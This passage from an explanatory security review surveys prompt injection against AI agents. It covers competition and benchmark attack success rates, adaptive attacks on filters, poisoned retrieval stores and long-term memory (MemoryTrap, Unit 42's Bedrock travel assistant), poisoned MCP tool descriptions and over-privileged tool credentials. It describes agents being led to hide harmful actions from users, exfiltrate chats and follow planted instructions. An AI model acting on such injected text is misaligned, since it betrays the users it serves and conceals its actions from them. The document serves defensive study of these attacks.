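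Dziemian and colleagues tested 13 models in 41 scenarios. The agent used tools for areas such as shopping, healthcare and finance in 18 scenarios, worked on code in 15, and operated a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard in eight. In each scenario, participants controlled one passage of outside data, such as a product review or a comment in a code file.

An attack normally counted as a success only if the agent carried out a specific harmful action and its final reply concealed what had happened. A language model judged whether the reply did so, and in most scenarios a program checked whether the agent had carried out the action. Requiring concealment makes the test more realistic, because most users read the final reply and not the log of tool calls.

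Participants made about 272,000 attempts, and 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents with ordinary tools were the most vulnerable (4.8%), followed by agents operating a computer (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%).

A success rate of 0.5% per attempt can still let attackers break many scenarios. Participants eventually broke 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds for Claude Opus 4.5, and all 37 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For every model, successes grew roughly in line with attempts, so participants weren't running out of attacks that worked. For an attacker who can send a thousand emails, these results matter more than the chance that any single email works.

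Dziemian and colleagues also took 2,679 of the successful attacks and tried them on all the models:

- Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models between 44% and 81% of the time.
- Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5.
- One group of nearly identical texts had worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

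A company therefore can't assume that attackers have to develop attacks from scratch for each new product. More capable models weren't clearly safer. The correlation between a model's score on a hard science test and its attack success rate was weak (r = −0.31) and not statistically significant, which isn't surprising with so few models.

These rates are not a reliable estimate of the chance of an attack in daily life. Unlike most real attackers, participants could see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. They also spread their effort unevenly across models and scenarios. The sponsors included companies whose models were tested, although participants saw the models only under random names.

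Dziemian and colleagues call the results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are in a single turn. That claim seems too strong, because a better-funded attacker with the same access could probably do better than volunteers did in three weeks.

### Models from 2026

The models in the competition are now about a year old, and their successors generally do better. Companies publish some of the newer results in system cards, which describe how they tested a model before release. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model had the best result so far on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark. According to Digital Applied's summary of the card (2026), attacks that adapt to the model succeeded 0.41% of the time against Mythos 5 in coding tasks, compared with 2.09% against Claude Opus 4.8.

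OpenAI's October figures for GPT-6 Sol show how much harder indirect injection is to stop than direct injection. Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that the model resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, so about 1 in 10,000 direct attacks succeeded, compared with about 1 in 35 indirect ones. The two figures may come from tests of different difficulty, but the indirect figure matters more for an agent that regularly reads email from strangers.

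Tests by outsiders can produce much higher numbers. For *FrontierBreach*, the security company PromptArmor took tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, and added attacks based on ones it had found in the real world. One task is to analyse a bond portfolio and recommend a trading strategy. The table shows some of the results for 22 models.

| Model | Developer | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
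| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 2.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 7.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 10.0% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 31.4% |
| Beam | Reflection AI | 72.9% |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 91.4% |

Google's models went from last place in the Gray Swan competition to first place here. Gemini 4 Carbon's lead over Gemini 4 Argon is within the margin of error, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in showing that agents are vulnerable, and it advertises its high success rates as an advantage over other benchmarks. Even so, a difference of 80 percentage points would help a buyer choose between two models.

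Outside testing alone is weak evidence that a model resists prompt injection. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists the Gray Swan competition's scenarios, Gray Swan's automated attacker and a public bug bounty among Beam's outside evaluations. PromptArmor's attacks still succeeded against Beam almost three times out of four.

### Attacks on the open web

Google searched for real prompt injections in Common Crawl, an archive of monthly snapshots of 2–3 billion web pages, and published the results in April 2026. Its researchers first searched for typical phrases, then used Gemini to flag text that was out of place on the page, and finally had people check the results. The phrase search alone could not have isolated real injections, because most pages that contain such phrases are articles about prompt injection.

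Many of the remaining cases were fairly harmless. Some website owners wanted visiting assistants to change their tone as a joke, and others wanted them to recommend a business or go away. One site tried to send AI visitors to a page that never finishes loading. A few injections aimed to steal data, and some aimed to delete the files on the user's machine. Google thought the deletion attempt it examined was unlikely to work, and it found little sign of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

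The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and Google expects attacks to increase in number and sophistication. In July, the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments (Mascellino, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, 2026). By August, criminals were developing tools for indirect injection, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026).

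Google's scan counts attempts, some of which may never have hijacked an agent. It leaves out most social media and all private email, so it would miss an attack like EchoLeak. A low count on the public web is therefore weak evidence about the risk to a company's inbox.

### Filters and training against an attacker who adapts

One common defence is to add instructions or markers that indicate which text the model should trust. Another is to train the model on examples of attacks. Developers can also use a filter, usually a smaller model, to block suspicious text before it reaches the agent. Many of these defences appeared to work very well in their original tests.

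In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) thought those tests were too easy because they mostly used fixed lists of known attacks, whereas a real attacker who fails will try something else. They therefore attacked 12 published defences with methods that adapt. A program proposed a text, tried it on the defended system, scored the result and used the score to improve the next attempt. More than 500 people also took part in a separate competition. The table shows how the automated search did against some of the defences.

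| Defence | How it works | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on example attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Filter the text with a separate detector | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Also filters the text with a detector | 71% |
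| MELON | Runs the agent again with a different request and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

With a fixed list of attacks, success rates had been as low as 1% for the first two defences and 2% for MetaSecAlign. Nasr and colleagues also compared the search with human attackers on a set of scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, and the human attackers collectively succeeded in all of them.

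These percentages are far above those from the Gray Swan competition, partly because they measure something different. The competition divided successes by all attempts, including failed drafts, while the search could revise its text many times against the same target. The search also used information that an outsider might lack, such as the filter's confidence score after each attempt. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take. The results therefore rule out strong claims about these defences but don't show that the defences are useless.

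The usefulness of an imperfect filter depends on the attacker. Willison argues that a filter which catches 99% of attacks is practically worthless in security, because an attacker will look for the remaining 1% and needs only one success to steal the data. This argument is convincing when the attacker is determined and has a specific target. Nasr and colleagues still see some value in filters against unsophisticated attacks, and most of the injections Google found on the web were unsophisticated. A filter is probably worth having as long as nobody gives the agent more access because of it.

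The effect of training is harder to judge. When Dziemian and colleagues reran the successful attacks from their competition, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Something in the newer model clearly helped, but Gemini 3 Pro hadn't taken part in the competition, so it faced only attacks that people had written for other models. *AutoPI* describes a fixed set of attacks as measuring robustness to a "frozen distribution".

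Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection may repeat the same attack in slightly different words.

The same concern applies to tests that give the attacker only one try. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li built a benchmark where an attacking model sees each response and can change its approach. When they counted only its first try, the success rate was between 0% and 1%. A developer who stopped testing there would have learned very little about what a persistent attacker could do.

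### Keeping untrusted text away from the plan

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) report in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that research since 2024 has converged on enforcing security outside the model. An injected instruction may still influence the model, but ordinary code limits its effects. Dziemian and colleagues concluded from their competition that training alone would not be enough and called for designs that keep untrusted text from controlling an agent's actions.

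CaMeL is a well-known example. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It divides the agent's work between two models and a program:

1. A planning model sees the user's request and the available tools, but none of the outside data. It writes a short program that lists the steps.
2. A second model reads the outside data and returns the pieces of information that the program needs. It cannot call any tools.
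3. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It keeps track of where each piece of information came from and who may see it, and checks each tool call against a security policy.

In the email example, the planning model would write a program that fetches the messages, has the second model pick out the urgent ones and shows a summary. The program has no step that marks messages as read, and the attacker's email can't add one because the planning model never reads the email.

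Fixing the agent's steps in advance doesn't stop an attacker from changing the data those steps use. Suppose the user asks the agent to send a report to an address mentioned in a document. An attacker who can edit the document can't add a step, but can change the address. The interpreter therefore tracks where each value came from, so the policy can block sending a confidential report to an address from an untrusted source, or require the user's approval first.

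Tracking origins in this way is a form of information-flow control, which is much older than language models. Each piece of data has labels for how far to trust it and who may read it. Anything the system derives from that data inherits the labels, so a summary of a secret document is also secret. Microsoft researchers used the same principle in FIDES, an agent design from 2025. FIDES can also store untrusted text in a variable so that the planning model doesn't see it.

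CaMeL cannot guarantee that a summary is correct. The second model still reads the attacker's email, which could make it describe the message about the deadline as not urgent. The agent would not change anything in the inbox, but the user might still miss the deadline.

CaMeL also makes agents less useful. On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents that handle things like email and travel bookings, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its guarantees in place, while an undefended agent completed 84%. The loss falls on tasks where the steps depend on what the agent reads, and many people want agents for such tasks. For example, if a user asks the agent to do whatever an email requests, the planning model can't write the steps without reading the email.

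Someone also has to write the policies. Loose policies let more attacks through, but strict ones interrupt the user with requests for approval, and people who see too many requests start to approve them without reading.

The policies also cover only the flows their authors thought of. A rule against sending internal data to outside servers could have stopped EchoLeak regardless of how the attacker worded the email, but only if Copilot's developers had realised that displaying an image in an answer counts as sending data.

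## Poisoned retrieval stores and long-term memory

A malicious email normally influences an agent only while the email is in the agent's context. But if a search index keeps a copy, or the agent writes a note based on it, the attacker's text can return weeks later in a different task. Retrieval stores hold documents for an agent to search, and long-term memory holds what the agent has saved. Attackers can poison both without an account on the system.

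### How a stored document reaches the model

Retrieval usually has five stages, and an outsider has more influence over some of them than others:

1. **Ingestion.** Software copies documents into the store from places such as a wiki, a ticket system or a mailbox. Anyone who can edit those sources can add text, including strangers if the store takes in email or web pages.
2. **Splitting.** A program cuts each document into short passages. The operator sets the rules for this.
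3. **Conversion to vectors.** A model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The operator or a supplier controls this model.
4. **Ranking.** The system also turns the user's question into a vector and looks for the closest passages. A common measure is cosine similarity, (a · b) / (|a| |b|), which equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Outsiders can't change the formula, but they can word a passage so that it scores well.
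5. **Adding to the context.** The highest-ranked passages go to the model along with the question, often with little indication of who wrote them.

An attacker who can write only at the first stage can still affect the last two. EchoLeak worked this way because Copilot itself fetched the outsider's email.

### Planted documents

PoisonedRAG, a well-known attack from 2024, used planted passages with two parts, according to *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026). One part made the passage rank highly for a chosen question, and the other led the model to the attacker's answer. One version of the attack required knowledge of the retrieval model's internals, while another worked without it by putting the question itself in the passage. Some later attacks use natural-looking documents that appear authoritative.

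AgentPoison, also from 2024, attacked the memories and knowledge bases of agents, but it assumed the attacker could write to them directly. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) argues that such assumptions limit how far the results apply to real deployments.

*SilentRetrieval* (2026) reports a more demanding test, in which the attacker plants only one document per question and the text reads fluently. In a store of 8.8 million passages, the planted document reached the top ten results 81.3% of the time, and the model gave the attacker's answer 54.8% of the time. In a store of 361,000 passages, the figures were only slightly higher, at 84.6% and 57.5%. Across four language models, the attacker's answer appeared 48.6% to 57.5% of the time.

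A large store gives little protection here because a planted passage competes mainly with passages on the same subject. However, the attacker knew each question in advance, whereas someone attacking a company's assistant would have to guess what employees will ask. Questions about the refund policy are easy to guess, but most others are hard to predict.

*RAGuard* (2026) describes a defence that trains the retriever to resist false passages and then filters what it returns. Its tests used stores in which 5% to 30% of the passages were poisoned. The poisoned share is a poor measure of the danger, since *SilentRetrieval* got its documents into the top ten 74.2% of the time with a share of only 0.016%. *RAGuard* also assumes that the store contains the correct document. An attacker could make that assumption false by inventing a policy on a matter the company has never written about.

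### How an agent forms a memory

Agents save facts, records of past tasks and sometimes procedures, which are reusable instructions for a type of task. Dash and colleagues identify four ways in which this happens:

| Route | What starts it | What determines the content |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | Text that tells the agent to remember something | The instruction |
| Standing policy | Anything the agent reads during a task | The model, following a rule such as "save relevant information" |
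| Compaction | The context gets too long, or the session ends | The model, as it summarises |
| Experience to procedure | The agent finishes a task or recovers from an error | The model, as it turns its steps into a procedure |

An outsider usually can't open the memory files, but all four routes draw on the context, which may contain the outsider's text. OpenClaw, for example, uses the compaction route when it runs a silent extra turn before condensing a conversation.

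Products also recall memories differently. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) report in *Hidden in Memory* that ChatGPT puts every saved memory into the context, while the memory system Mem0 searches for similar ones. Dash and colleagues report that HERMES, an agent from Nous Research, loads its memory at the start of each session, whereas OpenClaw recalls memories only when the model searches for them. According to OpenClaw, however, its file of durable facts also loads every session.

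Some stores belong to one user, and others serve several users or agents. A poisoned store can do three kinds of harm:

- **False facts.** The entry contains no instruction, only a wrong claim, such as a made-up refund policy.
- **Hidden instructions.** The entry tells the agent to do something when it comes back. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, give the example of a false preference for forwarding invoices to a certain address, which the agent would apply to every future invoice.
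- **Leakage.** The store, or an agent that reads it, gives one user's data to somebody else.

### Experiments with one poisoned document

*Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) divides an attack on memory into writing, retrieval and use. The overall chance of success is the product of the three:

P(success) = P(written) × P(recalled, if written) × P(used, if recalled)

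Published success rates often cover only one of these factors, so a figure near 100% can be less alarming than it looks.

Pulipaka and colleagues measured all three. Their attacker controlled one document that the user gave to the assistant, such as a news article or a code file, but couldn't see the assistant's memory or take part in later conversations. The attack used a reusable text that could carry many different false memories. The table shows results for assistants that write their own memories.

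| Model | Saved a false preference or belief | Saved a memory aimed at later actions | Acted on it in a related task, once recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much better at refusing to save the memories aimed at actions, but not nearly as good at ignoring them afterwards. These memories were retrieved in 94% to 98% of later tasks on related topics, but only 13% to 18% of those on unrelated topics. With all three stages combined, the attacks on related agent tasks succeeded 3% to 66% of the time, depending on the model.

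Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks by hand on each of three live products. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory 24 times, and Kimi saved it 22 times. The attacks had already worked in the laboratory, so the test confirms that real products are vulnerable but doesn't measure how often attacks would succeed in general.

An attack's success also depends on the type of memory. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) ran 486 cases on an agent similar to OpenClaw, using five models. False facts succeeded from start to finish 73.6% of the time, attempts to change the agent's actions 35.5%, and attempts to change its preferences only 6.8%. Pulipaka and colleagues found that false preferences and beliefs affected 42% to 85% of related conversations once the assistant recalled them, which is hard to reconcile with the 6.8% figure. The two teams used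 different tasks, and one low result is not enough to assume that preferences are safe.

In the same experiments, attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, had the lowest overall success rate in every area tested. The model saved the poisoned content at least 85% of the time but seldom acted on what it recalled, so replacing it with a more capable model could make the agent less secure.

Dash and colleagues compared two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, running on the same model. Poison entered OpenClaw's memory in 34% of tests and HERMES's in 67%. Once there, it affected a later session 17% of the time in OpenClaw and 65% in HERMES. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES. They attribute the gap to HERMES saving more freely and loading its memory automatically, both of which also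 make it more useful on long projects. They tested only one model, GPT-OSS-120B, and in many cases they supplied the malicious text directly instead of having the agent fetch it.

Most of these models already have successors, but newer models can also be vulnerable. *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 5.5 with a web page where a seller used an image to ask the agent to remember a preference. The agent saved the preference in 52.5% of runs. In a later session, it favoured the seller's low-scoring option in 40% of runs, compared with 2.5% when the image was harmless.

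### Stores that already contain a history

Many experiments start with an empty memory, where a poisoned entry has few others to compete with. Yang and colleagues tested five memory systems with GPT-5.6 Luna and added one malicious passage to one tool result. In runs that began with an empty memory and stayed in one area of work, their strongest attacks affected 9% to 46% of later tasks, depending on the memory system.

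They then gave each system about 50 ordinary conversations before the attack, and mixed several areas of work. The share of affected tasks fell to between 0% and 5.3%. Part of that fall comes from the mixed work, but the earlier conversations had a clear effect of their own. In mixed work, the memory system Letta recalled the poison in 56% of later tasks without those conversations and in only 8% with them. None of those recalls led to the attacker's action.

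This is good news for people who have used an agent for months, but even a low rate per task can lead to a successful attack over many tasks. With the memory system Memora, the agent carried out the attacker's aim at least once in 45% of the runs with a history. The higher figures are more relevant to new users, who start with an empty memory.

Some memory systems keep only selected facts from a conversation, which offers limited protection. Mem0, which works this way, stored the basic version of the poison in 61% of runs and an improved version in 77%. *MemPoison* (2026) presents an attack designed to survive such selection.

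### When the attack and its effect are sessions apart

Xie and colleagues compare poisoned memory to stored cross-site scripting, an older attack in which someone leaves malicious code in a website's database, for example by posting it in a comment. The code runs when another visitor opens the page, which can be long after the attacker has left.

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an expense report. An imported note tells the agent to name a different company as the recipient of future reimbursements, and the agent saves this as a rule. Someone then removes the note. In a later session, the user asks for a routine summary and gets one that is complete and well written but names the wrong recipient.

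A check on either session alone would probably miss the attack, because the suspicious text appears only in the first session and the wrong payment only in the second. In tests with OpenClaw and the coding agent Claude Code, agents followed a saved rule from outside content in 59% to 76% of later tasks. On average, in 56% of the tasks, the agent made the attacker's choice and finished the work with no visible anomaly. These rates count only cases where the agent had saved the rule, and the first task made saving it easier by asking the agent to adopt a workflow convention.

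*When AI Remembers Too Much* describes an attack on a travel assistant that Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built on Amazon's Bedrock Agents. The service summarises each session when it ends and adds the summary to the agent's instructions in the next session. Hidden text on a web page targeted the summarising step, so the assistant answered the user's travel question as usual in the first session. In later sessions, it silently sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server.

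Unit 42 published the attack in October 2025 as a demonstration and did not report a success rate. It had left Bedrock's optional protection against prompt attacks switched off. Amazon replied that switching it on provides effective protection.

Cleaning up is harder than after an ordinary injection, because deleting the malicious email or web page leaves the memory in place. Someone has to find and delete the saved entry and possibly copies of it, since an agent that acts on a poisoned memory may save a record of what it did that also contains the poisoned content. In A-MEM, another system that Yang and colleagues tested, 63% of the poisoned recalls under the strongest attacks included such a later copy, which would have remained if only the original entry had been deleted.

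An expiry date limits how long an unnoticed poisoned entry can cause harm. Bedrock Agents lets developers keep memories for up to 365 days, and a shorter period would help. But a poisoned entry can cause harm on the first day, and a copy saved later may get a new expiry date. Yang and colleagues tested five systems. The effect faded over later sessions in four of them, but Letta still followed the poisoned memory in about 15% of tasks after more than 30 sessions.

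Rolling the memory back to an earlier version removes the copies as well, but it also deletes everything useful that the agent has learned since. To choose the right version, the owner needs to know when the poisoning began. That requires a log of who or what caused each write, which many agents don't keep. Yang and colleagues list systematic tests of memory defences as future work, so it is hard to say how well either measure works in practice.

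### MemoryTrap and Claude Code

Cisco found a way to poison the memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A researcher there later named it MemoryTrap in OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*. The attack started with a routine task:

1. A developer asks Claude Code to set up a project from an untrusted code repository.
2. The agent notices that the project needs some software packages and offers to install them. The developer approves.
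3. One package runs a script during installation, which is a normal feature of the packaging system. The script has the developer's own rights on the machine.
4. The script overwrites the memory files of every project, not just the new one. It also changes global settings so that the attacker's text enters the context with each request and memory loading turns itself back on.

In the version Cisco examined, the first 200 lines of each memory file went into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model treats as most authoritative. Cisco first planted a harmless instruction to begin every answer with a certain phrase, and Claude complied each time. Cisco then planted bad security advice. When the researchers asked where to keep an access key, Claude recommended putting it in the project's source code and gave no warning.

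Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. It also told Cisco that it treats the user of the machine as fully trusted, so scripts running as that user are allowed to change settings and memories, and users are responsible for checking what they install.

Anthropic has a point, because a script with the developer's permissions could have stolen the key directly. Poisoning the assistant's memory, however, let the attacker give bad advice that seemed to come from a trusted assistant and continued after the developer deleted the repository. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Cisco's Idan Habler warned that one poisoned memory could also reach other users and agents.

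The fix reduces the authority of a poisoned memory but does not stop memory from being poisoned. Wang and colleagues tested a later version of Claude Code, 2.1.228, and it still followed saved rules from outside content in about 60% of eligible tasks. They ran it with OpenAI and Google models, so Claude models might have done better.

### Leaks between users

The obvious protection against leaks is a separate store for each user. Retrieval needs the same separation, enforced outside the model.

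Default settings can undo this separation. In April 2026, Unit 42's *Cracks in the Bedrock* reported overly broad permissions in AgentCore, Amazon's platform for running agents. According to SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’*, the starter toolkit created permissions that let any agent read and poison the memory of every other agent in the same account. Amazon said nobody should use those automatically created permissions in production. That is reasonable for a starter kit, but developers often keep default settings that work.

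Sharing also lets an ordinary user poison the memory that others rely on. MINJA, a 2025 attack, plants entries just by sending the agent queries. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reports a 98.2% success rate for planting entries, the first stage of the attack.

Separate stores limit how far poison spreads, but they don't stop an agent from leaking its own user's data. Unit 42's travel assistant kept each user's memory separate, but the attacker still received the victim's conversations. Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* describes a similar problem in Google's assistant, where an injected prompt could make it use its browsing feature to send the user's saved information and location to an outside website.

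### Source labels and review before saving

Source labels in the context, like OpenClaw's markers, work only if the model acts on them. Pulipaka and colleagues marked outside documents as untrusted and told the assistants not to form memories from them. This cut the rate at which GPT-5.5 saved false preferences and beliefs from 99.8% to 4.6%. GPT-5.4 still saved them 69.6% of the time, and 84.0% of the time when the attack was adapted to the defence. Another defence, an optimised warning, reduced Kimi K2.6's rate to 6.2%, but an adapted attack raised it to 64.6%.

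Dash and colleagues recommend recording every memory's source outside the model, so that ordinary code can restrict or quarantine entries from untrusted sources. CaMeL and FIDES track data in a similar way. Compaction complicates this because it may combine the user's wishes and content from a stranger's web page in one sentence. Giving the summary the lower level of trust is the safe choice, but a lot of useful memory could then be quarantined.

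Accurate labels can also fail to help. Microsoft (2026) studied links in email traffic for 60 days and found that 31 companies had used 50 different prompts to try to make AI assistants remember the companies as trusted sources. Many of the prompts were behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on ordinary business websites. When a user clicks the button, the assistant receives the company's text as the user's own message, so a source label would mark it as coming from the user. Microsoft counted attempts, and their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time.

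Reviewing each memory before the agent saves it would address the problem more directly. Automatic review catches commands more easily than false information. The best of the four injection detectors that Dash and colleagues tested caught 84% of attacks with obvious signs, such as an order to remember something, but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary information. Retraining detectors on memory attacks didn't help much.

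A person may recognise a false statement about their own life or business, but only if they see it. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* describes a 2025 demonstration by Johann Rehberger, in which Gemini's safeguards generally stopped a document from using the memory tool directly. Instead, the document instructed Gemini to offer the user more information about Einstein and to save false memories if the user replied with a word like "yes". Google rated both the likelihood and impact as low, and Gemini showed a notice when it saved a memory. Rehberger recommended asking the user for explicit confirmation before saving. That request should show the exact text of the memory, because the user in the demonstration had agreed only to hear more about Einstein.

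## Tools, credentials and other agents

An agent's tools determine how much damage an injection can do, and they also give attackers more ways in. The model reads a description that each tool's author wrote, and the tool's code may itself be malicious.

### The steps of a tool call

Suppose an agent has to email a customer about a booking. Researchers have published weaknesses at every step:

| Step | What happens | What can go wrong |
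|---|---|---|
| Read | The model receives the name and description of each tool | A description may contain hidden instructions |
| Select | The model picks the tool that seems to fit | An attacker can word a description so that the model prefers it |
| Fill in arguments | The model supplies the recipient and the text | Injected text can change either |
| Run | The tool's code runs under some identity | The identity may have too many rights, or the code may handle its input unsafely |
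| Return | The output goes into the context | The output may contain instructions |

### MCP and poisoned descriptions

Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI assistants to tools and data. A supplier publishes an MCP server, a program that offers tools such as "send message". When the agent's application connects, it requests the list of tools and adds the server's descriptions of them to the model's context. A server can therefore influence the model before the agent calls any of its tools, as Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) points out.

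Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) called this "tool poisoning". Six days later, the security company published a demonstration, Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), in which an agent had access to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious one:

1. The malicious server offers a trivial tool that returns a fact of the day. The user sees a harmless description and approves it.
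2. The next time the server starts, it supplies a different description, with instructions about how to use WhatsApp. The application doesn't notify the user of the change.
3. The user asks the agent to send a WhatsApp message. The agent follows the planted instructions and sends the user's chat history to the attacker through the trusted WhatsApp server.

The agent never called the malicious tool. Sandboxing the malicious server would not have helped, because the attack needed only the tool's description. WhatsApp's encryption didn't help either, because the agent reads and sends messages as the user.

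The application asked the user to confirm the outgoing message, but the confirmation window showed an unfamiliar phone number and what looked like a short greeting. The user had to scroll sideways to see the stolen text.

Invariant Labs then tried the attack without a malicious server. The attacker sent the user a WhatsApp message, which the agent read when it listed recent chats, and the agent leaked the user's contacts. This took more effort than poisoning a tool description. Invariant Labs suggests this may be because models are trained to give tool output less authority than tool descriptions. Both tests were single demonstrations, so they don't show how often such attacks would work.

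The coding tool Cursor had a similar problem with approvals. Researchers from Check Point showed, according to Datadog Security Labs' *npm supply chain attacks, Amazon Bedrock security, and MCP vulnerabilities*, that an attacker could wait for a user to approve a harmless configuration file and then add a malicious command to it without Cursor asking again. An application could prevent this by asking for approval again whenever the approved text changes.

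### Competing to be chosen

An agent with thousands of tools can't read every description for every task. It often chooses in two stages, which Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, write roughly as follows:

- **Retrieval:** Dₖ = Top-k(q; D). A retriever compares the task q with all the descriptions D and keeps the k most similar.
- **Selection:** d* = E(q, Dₖ). The language model E reads this shortlist and picks one tool, d*.

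The ToolHijacker attack plants one tool whose description has two parts, like the passages in PoisonedRAG. One part resembles the tasks that users are likely to request, so that the tool reaches the shortlist. The other is written to make the model choose the tool. In a test on one task with GPT-4o, the retrieval part alone always got the tool onto the shortlist, but the model chose it only 5% of the time. The selection part alone succeeded 63% of the time, and the two together succeeded 99% of the time.

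Over seven tasks, each worded in 100 ways, GPT-4o chose the malicious tool 96.43% of the time when the library held 199 genuine tools and 85.14% of the time when it held 9,650. The attacker couldn't see the library, query the model or read the users' requests, and developed the tool's description on a different model.

The defences did poorly. A model trained with StruQ, a method for separating instructions from data, still chose the malicious tool 99.71% of the time. A detector that looks for unnatural text missed about 86% of the tool descriptions written without using a model's internal calculations, probably because they read much like ordinary ones.

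All eight target models are now old. The attack also assumes the malicious tool is already in the library, which is realistic for a public marketplace but much less so for a short list that a company maintains itself.

*ToolFlood* (2026) describes a later variation that hides the legitimate tools from the agent. It also summarises another, in which harmless-looking tool descriptions make the agent call a tool more often and leak private data. Attacks may become hard to distinguish from marketing, since any company that sells a tool benefits when agents choose it.

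Attacks still often succeed against newer models. *GatewayBench* (2026) tested software that connects an agent to many MCP servers. With GPT-5.4, attacks through tools succeeded 45% to 54% of the time when the software used a flat list of tools, but only about 31% of the time when it used a hierarchy. GPT-5.1 appeared safer in one hierarchical setup, where about 21% of attacks succeeded, but it also completed only 47.5% of its ordinary tasks. A low attack success rate is hard to interpret without the success rate on ordinary tasks, because GPT-5.1 had trouble finding the right tools and so often failed at the attacker's task too.

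### Arguments and unsafe code

By the time a model fills in a tool's arguments, it may already have read an attacker's text. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Contentful/Mcp-Tools package* (2026) describes a flaw in the MCP server of Contentful, a system for managing website content. Two of the server's tools let the model supply the address of the service to contact. The server attached its own access token to every request, so anyone who could influence that address could receive the token.

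Akamai describes an older type of flaw, SQL injection, in the MCP server for the Apache Doris database. In SQL injection, a database runs hostile input as a command. The server already had a component that checked each user's identity and clearance and validated every query before running it.

Programmers should distrust the arguments a model passes to a tool, even when the person using the agent is a trusted employee, just as they have known for decades not to trust what a visitor types into a web form.

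### Whose rights the tool uses

A tool may run with the permissions of the user who made the request, or with those of an account that belongs to the agent or the MCP server. Trend Micro notes that MCP servers often hold the credentials for a data source without restricting access by user role.

This makes the agent a potential confused deputy. Suppose a sales employee may see only the customers in one region, but the company's agent queries the database through an account that can read every region:

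1. The employee asks the agent for a list of all customers.
2. The agent sends a query under its own account.
3. The database checks the agent's rights, finds the query permitted and returns every record.
4. The agent shows the employee records that the database would have refused to show them directly.

The database worked correctly, but the query didn't identify the employee behind it. The employee might have made an innocent mistake, or an email containing injected instructions might have triggered the query. Telling the model to respect regional limits would help only when the model followed that instruction. OpenAI advises companies that authorisation controls must remain effective even when an agent is mistaken or misaligned. Here, that means passing the employee's identity to the database, which then applies that employee's limits.

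That would stop the employee from seeing other regions, but an attacker who hijacks a senior manager's agent through an injection still gets whatever the manager may see. Least privilege therefore has to apply to the task as well as the person. An agent answering a question about one invoice doesn't need to read the whole customer table, even if the person asking is allowed to.

When one server holds many people's access, a single breach can expose many accounts. This happened at the German web host Mittwald, which ran an MCP server that let customers' AI assistants manage their websites. According to *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026), an attacker exploited a flaw in the server on 27 October 2026 and read the session tokens of customers who had used it. A session token proves that someone has already logged in, so the attacker needed neither a password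 nor a second login factor.

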